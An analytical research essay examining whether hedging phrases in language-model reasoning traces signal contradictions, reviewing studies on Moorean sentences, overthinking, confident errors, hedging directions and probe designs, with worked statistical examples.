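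The philosopher Seth Yalcin argued in *Epistemic Modals* (2007) that the "might" sentence differs from Moore's, which becomes acceptable as a supposition: "Suppose it is raining and I don't believe that it is." But "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" still sounds wrong, although nobody is asserting anything. On Yalcin's account, a body of information supports "It is raining" if rain is falling in every possibility it leaves open, and "It might not be raining" if rain is absent from at least one. No consistent body of information can support both, so the two claims conflict even though "might not" is weaker than "not".

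In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 language models judge Moorean sentences. They built three sentences from each of 200 claims: a coherent one ending "but that's okay", a contradiction ending "but it isn't", and a Moorean one ending "but I don't believe that". The models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often, and the contradictions least often. When the speaker was a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. The models' judgments therefore depended on whether the speaker was vouching for the claim. The study did not test sentences with "might".

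Reasoning traces can easily contain the disputed form, as in "The total is 44, though it might not be." An annotator who follows Yalcin would call this a conflict. Another might think the second half weakens the first to "The total is probably 44", so the two halves don't conflict. Giving steps like this their own label would let researchers check whether their results depend on which reading they choose.

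### Why models might hedge at a contradiction

Suppose a model derives x = 3 and later gets x = 5. If it detects the contradiction, it may write "Wait, that can't be right" or "x might be 5". The contradiction would then have caused the hedge. The experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B partly supports this, but altering a number made words like "Wait" clearly more likely in fewer than half of the pairs.

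*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also seems to support the idea. It studies "overthinking", in which a model keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer and ends up with a wrong one. It reports that in over 67% of these cases, the model explicitly reconsiders, which the paper equates with hedging, before abandoning an approach.

The figure comes from Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, and their finding is narrower. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and recorded its answer at reasoning lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They then read 80 cases in which a right answer had turned into a wrong one:

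| What happened | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it | 54 | 67.5% |
| The model tried another valid method and made a mistake | 16 | 20.0% |
| The output became repetitive and unfocused | 10 | 12.5% |

The 67.5% is the share of cases in which the model rejected a correct answer, not the share in which it hedged before abandoning an approach. It excludes the 16 cases that most clearly involve a new approach.

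Zhou and colleagues also give no matching figure for wrong answers that became right, so reconsideration may be just as common when it corrects an error. In a separate analysis of 312 long traces that the model wrote without being forced to continue, 71% contained a phrase such as "wait", "actually" or "let me reconsider". The two percentages count different things, but reconsideration is too common in long traces for 67.5% to be remarkable by itself.

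Two details of the experiment add to the doubt. Zhou and colleagues made the model reason for longer by appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early, so they prompted some of the reconsideration themselves. Their published counts are also hard to follow. They say each count covers all the answer changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so it should fall as the starting length rises. But the number of right answers that turned wrong rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, so it is unclear how many cases were available to sample.

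Even if the 67.5% figure were reliable, it would not measure contradictions. In one of the 54 cases, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, but later wrote that it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. This is a revision rather than a contradiction, because the model withdrew its first answer.

This is a general problem for the proxy. A model that detects a contradiction will often hedge and then resolve it, while an undetected contradiction prompts no hedge and stays in the trace. Hedges could therefore be a good sign that a model has detected a conflict and still be rare around the contradictions that remain in the finished trace.

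### Two lists of phrases

Lee and colleagues count hedging and contradiction separately. Their hedging list includes "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "not sure" and "on second thought", but not "perhaps", "might" or "possibly". Most of its phrases show that the model is pausing to reconsider, not that it is less committed to a claim. Their contradiction list includes "which is impossible", "can't be right" and "but we just showed". These phrases appear when a model points out a contradiction, so the list would miss any that the model overlooked and would flag many proofs by contradiction. Lee and colleagues do not report checking either list against human labels.

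The two counts don't always move together. Lee and colleagues developed a training method called DASH, which rewards the parts of a trace that lead to a correct intermediate answer and penalises the parts that lead away from one. They added it to an existing training method and compared the results on four maths benchmarks:

| | Without DASH | With DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 tokens | 0.61 | 0.53 |
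| Contradiction phrases per trace | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Average accuracy | 58.1% | 59.4% |

Hedging became rarer and contradiction phrases more common. Lee and colleagues interpret this as better self-monitoring, and one of their examples fits. A model trained with DASH ran into four impossibilities in a problem about circles, traced them to a misunderstanding of how the circles touch, and reached the right answer. A model trained without it tried one set of numbers after another and never finished. But more contradiction phrases did not always mean better reasoning. On the AIME 2025 benchmark, they increased while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

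Hedging phrases didn't distinguish traces with right answers from traces with wrong ones either. In 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, hedging phrases appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words whether or not the final answer was correct.

### Wrong answers without hedges

If hedges don't mark errors well, they may not mark contradictions well either, although errors and contradictions are different. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key piece of information missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

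Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Models did hedge more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was still a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.56. The arithmetic is simple if one just asks whether an answer is hedged, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is

AUROC = (1 + r − f) / 2

where r is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. With r = 0.247 and f = 0.111, this gives 0.57. The reported 0.56 is for a scale with three levels: hedged, qualified and assertive.

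Because of the middle level, the 75.3% of wrong answers counted as unhedged includes answers with "likely" or "generally", which many people would call hedges, as well as plain statements. Sadi and colleagues note that "unhedged" in their results means only that the raters did not code the answer as hedged. The share of wrong answers with no softening at all must therefore be somewhat lower.

The incomplete questions left out needed information, which was an obvious reason for uncertainty. About a third of the responses to them were requests for clarification or refusals, and the rest were guesses. Among the wrong answers, 27.3% were hedged when information was missing and 22.3% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about whom or what the question referred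 to.

These results measure error, not contradiction, and a short answer may contain only one claim. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to be concise and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. The same models might hedge more in a long reasoning trace.

### Contradictions between confident sentences

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, provide early evidence that models make incompatible claims in fluent prose. They had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the same model the preceding text and asked for another sentence in the same place. In one case, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and its second sentence was "He was born in 1960." Neither sentence is hedged, and both are wrong, since he was born in 1957.

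Human annotators found at least one such contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The rate ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. These rates show that a model can give incompatible answers on different attempts, either because it has inconsistent beliefs or because it is guessing. They don't measure contradiction within a text, because the original description contains only one of the two birth dates. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different parts of a text for later work.

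Their detector compares the claims instead of looking for signs of doubt. When ChatGPT was shown both sentences and asked to explain whether they contradicted each other, 84.2% of its flags on its own text were correct, and it found 83.2% of the contradictions. In a reasoning trace, a detector would still have to find the two claims. Unlike a search for "perhaps", a search for claims about the same quantity would at least look for pairs that could conflict.

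### How the definition can decide the result

Researchers could get opposite results for hedging just by defining contradiction differently. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions when given flawed passages. In one example, the question is whether the temperature will exceed 28°C. According to a forecast, the temperature may reach 30°C, but according to a separate alert, it will not exceed 27°C. Muhamed and colleagues count this as a contradiction, and the model is supposed to refuse.

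That label makes sense for a test of whether the passages settle a question. It is logically debatable, because the forecast and the alert may rest on different information. The forecaster may have been right that 30°C was possible, given what was known that morning, even if later measurements ruled it out. An annotator using Wang and colleagues' rule, which excludes hedged alternatives, could also reject the example, since nobody asserted that the temperature would reach 30°C.

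Other hedges in RefusalBench remove the contradiction. One example gives a lake's area as approximately 100 km² and then as 98 km². Muhamed and colleagues treat this as a minor discrepancy, and the model should still answer whether the lake is larger than 90 km².

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of passages. Twenty are outright contradictions without hedges, 20 pair a "may" statement with a certain one, and 60 are clearly consistent, though 15 of those contain a hedge. A detector flags every pair with a hedge.

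| | "May" against a certainty counts as a contradiction | It doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in the test | 40 | 20 |
| Contradictions flagged | 20 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Consistent pairs flagged | 15 of 60 (25%) | 35 of 80 (44%) |
| Precision | 57% | 0% |

Both columns use the same passages and detector, but hedging looks like a moderately useful sign of contradiction under the broad definition and a sign of consistency under the narrow one.

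### A worked example with 1,000 steps

Suppose annotators label a hypothetical set of 1,000 reasoning steps and find 20 contradictory ones, 6 of which are hedged. Of the 980 consistent steps, 245 are hedged. Hedging is more common in the contradictory steps (30% versus 25%), but it would be almost useless for detecting contradictions because only 6 of the 251 hedged steps are contradictory.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
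|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Consistent | 245 | 735 | 980 |
| Total | 251 | 749 | 1,000 |

Hedging is slightly more common in contradictory steps (30%) than in consistent ones (25%). But a detector that flags every hedged step has a precision of 6/251, or 2.4%, compared with 2% for choosing steps at random. Its recall is 30%, and its AUROC is (1 + 0.30 − 0.25)/2, or 0.525.

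Higher recall would not help much. If 14 of the 20 contradictory steps (70%) were hedged, precision would still be only 14/259, or 5.4%, because 245 consistent steps are also hedged. Researchers can therefore learn little about a detector from a figure like 67% unless they also know how common hedging is in consistent steps.

The sample is also too small to show that the two hedging rates differ. With 6 hedged steps out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 52%, which includes 25%. Researchers would need about 600 contradictory steps to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 30% from one of 25%, even if they knew the rate for consistent steps exactly. If 2% of steps were contradictory, they would have to label about 30,000 steps to find that many.

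### How to validate the proxy

To properly test whether hedging words indicate a contradiction, researchers need to label hedging and contradiction separately on the same reasoning steps. The traces should come from models reasoning normally, without an inserted "Wait". One group of annotators could label contradictions under a strict rule while another labels hedges. The first group would still need to see the hedges, because deleting "may" from a sentence can make it contradict a sentence it was compatible with.

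Researchers should also decide in advance whether a hedge must appear in the earlier claim, the later claim, or the sentence after them to count. A hedge in either claim may remove the contradiction, while a "wait" just after the second claim may show that the model has detected it. Counting these together could hide a useful signal.

People can label such distinctions, though not always at the first attempt. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed only moderately when they first coded verbal uncertainty (kappa 0.50), but they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring again. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two raters read 100 traces in which models judged personal disputes, and separated checks that could have changed the model's direction from "surface hedging without substantive reconsideration". They agreed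 well (kappa 0.77). A language model that used their examples to label further traces agreed somewhat less with the human labels (kappa 0.66). The same approach could separate hedges that respond to a conflict from hedges that are just stylistic habit.

None of these studies compares hedges with labelled contradictions in the same reasoning steps. Lee and colleagues come closest, because they count hedging phrases and phrases that signal a contradiction in the same traces. But their count would miss any contradiction that the model's text doesn't signal.

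To test whether contradictions cause hedging, researchers could also repeat the DeepSeek experiment with control edits that are as surprising as the original ones but leave the trace consistent, then count the hedges the model writes next. If hedging rose equally after both kinds of edit, a detector based on hedges would also flag unusual but consistent steps.

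## Are hedging and contradiction separate signals inside the model?

A probe trained to find contradictions might also respond to hedges, which would cause false alarms whenever a reasoning trace became tentative. Researchers have found internal signals that control hedging, but they used texts without contradictions, so their results don't show whether hedging and contradiction have separate signals.

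### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a hedging direction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the models trivia questions, told them to hedge when unsure, and had a larger Llama model score how uncertain each answer sounded. To find the direction, they took the mean activation for the questions with the most uncertain answers and subtracted the mean for those with the least uncertain ones. They used activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction therefore reflects a hedge the model is about to write, which may differ from its response to a hedge it reads.

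To compare directions, Ji and colleagues used cosine similarity:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Directions learned from three trivia datasets had high cosine similarity with one another from the middle layers onwards. Directions from different models can't be compared this way because each model has its own activation space, but the pattern was the same in all three models. A direction learned from one dataset also changed how much the models hedged on the other two.

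The direction may reflect refusals to answer more than hedging words like "perhaps". The scoring instructions gave "I don't know" the maximum uncertainty of 1, but gave an answer containing "I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may" only 0.4. When Ji and colleagues later used the direction to correct answers, they built the uncertain group from answers that scored at least 0.9, so most of them were probably refusals.

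The steering results fit this explanation. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, the model correctly answered the Harlem River. With moderate steering along the direction, it expressed uncertainty but still gave the right name. With stronger steering, it responded that it couldn't verify the name at all.

### Stated doubt and disagreement between answers

Ji and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread across the groups. This spread is closer to contradiction, since a model that gives two different dates has contradicted itself across attempts. The table shows how strongly the spread correlated with stated uncertainty on each dataset.

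| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The low correlations suggest that a model can give conflicting answers without hedging. But refusals partly explain these correlations. A model that answers "I don't know" ten times has high stated uncertainty and no disagreement among its answers. In one breakdown, such consistent refusals made up 31% of the PopQA responses, compared with 1.4% for TriviaQA.

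The grouping could also miss contradictions. Asked when McDonald's sold its millionth burger, the model answered 1954 on one attempt and 1955 on two others, and the method put all three answers in the same group.

### What steering changed

Ji and colleagues then shifted the model's activations along the hedging direction when an answer looked likely to be false. They made the shift larger when the model's sampled answers disagreed but its wording was confident. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

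Random vectors also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA, they lowered the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the hedging direction lowered it to 19.0%, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on the specific direction. On the other two datasets, the hedging direction reduced the rate more than twice as much as random vectors did. These results are good evidence that the hedging direction affects how a model expresses doubt, but the experiment didn't test how activations along that direction change when a text contradicts itself.

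### Twenty features for "might" and "could"

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studies hedging in Qwen3-4B using short logic stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the correct answer is that the pencil is in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the correct answer is that the pencil might be in the blue one.

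Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders to split the model's computation into features. Transcoders resemble SAEs but reproduce the calculation that part of a layer performs instead of reconstructing an activation vector. They ranked the features by how much each feature's activity differed between certain and uncertain stories, and separately by how strongly each feature pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" instead of "is" or "did". They kept the 20 uncertainty features with the best combined rankings.

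Amplifying these features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. Switching them off in stories that the model had answered correctly reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 0%. Switching off random features had almost no effect, and switching off the top 20 certainty features didn't change the answers. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is assertive by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default.

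The same features had less effect on other ways of expressing doubt. Amplifying them threefold changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know", but lowered only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5 when the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A probe for "might" may therefore miss doubt that a model expresses in another form.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also used questions from *Is This Just Fantasy?* about 70 probable and 70 improbable events. They set the features to their typical values in the stories, or up to five times those values, and had another model rate how certain the answers sounded. For probable events, some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger amplification added little. For improbable events, stronger amplification produced a larger shift, and some answers became "very uncertain".

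The researchers set the features' values themselves, so this test doesn't show whether reading about an improbable event activates those features. An improbable event also isn't a contradiction. A third version of the pencil story could test contradiction by ruling out all three boxes, whereas the uncertain version leaves two possible and the certain version leaves one. If the 20 features were as active in the contradictory version as in the uncertain one, the model would be using some of the same features for contradiction and uncertainty.

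### Separating hedging from negation in text encoders

A text encoder turns a sentence into one vector, which programs can use to search for or classify text. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called MPNet to distinguish negation from hedging. GPT-3.5 wrote negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. Training moved the vector for each hedged version closer to the original sentence's vector and moved the vector for each negated version further away. The table shows the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and three other sentences on the topic.

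| Compared sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A claim that the evidence is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic agreement, ruling out doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before training, the denial was closer to the original claim than the emphatic agreement was. Training corrected this, but that correction doesn't show that the encoder represents hedging. Training rewards the encoder for placing "I will probably go to school" right next to "I will go to school", and the encoder could do that by ignoring "probably".

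Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't explicitly measure hedging. One benchmark does include hedged medical statements, and tests whether the hedged versions are closer to the original than the negated versions are. The encoder's score rose from 0.16 to 0.47 after training on both hedged and negated sentences, but training on negation alone gave 0.53. The hedging data was also noisy, because the list of cue words included "certainly", "undoubtedly" and "impossible".

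This result has limited relevance to generative models. It shows that training can teach a network to treat negation and hedging differently, but a generative model learns to predict the next token and may not organise its activations in the same way. Truong and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on their sentences, which raised its score on the medical benchmark from 0.56 to 0.76, but they tested it by prompting and did not examine its activations. The encoder also reads one sentence at a time, so its vectors cannot reflect a conflict between two sentences, which a detector for reasoning traces would need to find.

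### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

A cosine near zero between a contradiction direction and a hedging direction fitted in the same model wouldn't prove that the signals are separate, because adding hedges to a text can shift its activations along both directions. For example, if the contradiction probe uses the direction (1, 0) and the hedging probe uses (0, 1), their cosine is exactly zero. But if adding hedges shifts the activations by (1, 2), the hedging score rises by 2 and the contradiction score also rises by 1.

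*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, Lee's study of Gemma 3 4B, includes a set of 15 topics, each with a true, a false, an improbable, an anomalous and an impossible statement. The directions for truth and impossibility were close to perpendicular, yet the truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93. An impossibility probe also separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods perfectly on new topics, although Gemma labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods as contradictions in its answers. This is encouraging for contradiction detection, but the set is small and the study's abstract has no mention of hedged versions.

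Cosines near zero are also common by chance, since two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Noise in the estimates lowers the cosine too, so researchers need to check how similar each direction is when fitted on separate halves of the data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a behaviour it calls "derailing", and the two directions had a cosine of 0.82. If two halves of a contradiction dataset gave directions with a cosine of only 0.3, a cosine of 0.3 between the contradiction and hedging directions would be weak evidence that contradiction and hedging differ.

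### Crossing contradiction with hedging

A better test uses contradictory and consistent texts, each in a hedged and an unhedged version. The hedges must leave the contradictions intact, so the texts use "probably" rather than "possibly".

| | Unhedged | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The tower is in Paris. It is in Rome. | The tower is probably in Paris. It is probably in Rome. |
| Consistent | The tower is in Paris. It is not in Rome. | The tower is probably in Paris. It is probably not in Rome. |

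In these four texts, the word "not" is enough to predict the label. Hedging all eight of the earlier Eiffel Tower texts in the same way would fix this. Annotators should also check the hedged contradictions, because some readers may take the second sentence as a change of mind.

The next table gives idealised average scores for different kinds of probe.

| What the probe responds to | Contradictory, unhedged | Contradictory, hedged | Consistent, unhedged | Consistent, hedged |
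|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, adding up | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction, but less when hedged | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the probe responds equally to hedging and contradiction, unhedged contradictions and hedged consistent texts get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. An overall AUROC would partly hide this problem. Suppose the four types of text (hedged and unhedged contradictions, hedged and unhedged consistent texts) were equally common, and every text scored the average for its type. The overall AUROC would still be 0.875, and the AUROC on unhedged texts alone would be 1. Researchers should therefore report the false positive rate for hedged consistent texts separately.

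The training texts determine what the test shows. A probe trained only on unhedged texts shows whether an ordinary contradiction detector would react to hedges. A probe trained on all four types can learn to cancel out the effect of hedging, so its success would show only that some direction separates the labels.

Researchers could add a third version, in which the tower is possibly in Paris and possibly in Rome. These claims are compatible, so a contradiction probe should give them a low score. If the probe scored the "probably" version high and the "possibly" version low, it would be responding to what the hedges mean, not just to their presence.

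They should also run a hedging probe on the same texts. If the probe gave unhedged contradictions a high score, the model might be preparing to express doubt about them. This is plausible because the DeepSeek-R1 direction for self-correction partly lines up with the vectors for "Wait" and "But".

Nobody appears to have run this test, although a brief search of preprints could easily have missed a study that did.

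### Removing the hedging direction

If the contradiction probe responds to hedged texts, researchers can remove the hedging direction from the activations and test the probe again. If the hedging direction u has length 1 and the probe's weights are w, removing u changes the probe's score from w · h to

w · h − (u · h)(w · u)

If w and u are perpendicular, w · u is zero and the score doesn't change. In the earlier example, removing (0, 1) leaves the contradiction score of hedged texts 1 point too high. Removing the direction only at the layer the probe reads therefore has the same weakness as comparing cosines.

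Researchers should instead remove the average shift that hedging causes, or remove the hedging direction in earlier layers and let the model compute the rest. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its derailing direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a direction removed earlier. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 of 50 cases in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

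The hedging direction should come from different texts than those used to test it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing three directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them, but by only 0.2 percentage points on separate data.

Information about hedging may remain after a researcher removes a hedging probe's direction from a model's activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed probe directions from the activations of small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. New probes trained on the altered activations were as accurate as the old ones. This can happen because a model may store the same information twice. If a vector is (y, y) and a researcher removes the first number, a new probe can still read y from the second.

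Jiang's solution is to train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe can do better than chance. Researchers could use this procedure to remove hedging information, then retest the original contradiction probe and train a new one on the remaining activations. If the original fails but the new one succeeds on unfamiliar texts, the original relied on hedging information, but the activations also contain a separate signal for contradiction. If both fail, the two signals may be entangled, or the procedure may have removed so many directions that it damaged the other information in the activations. To tell these apart, researchers would need to remove the same number of random directions instead and see whether the contradiction probes still work.
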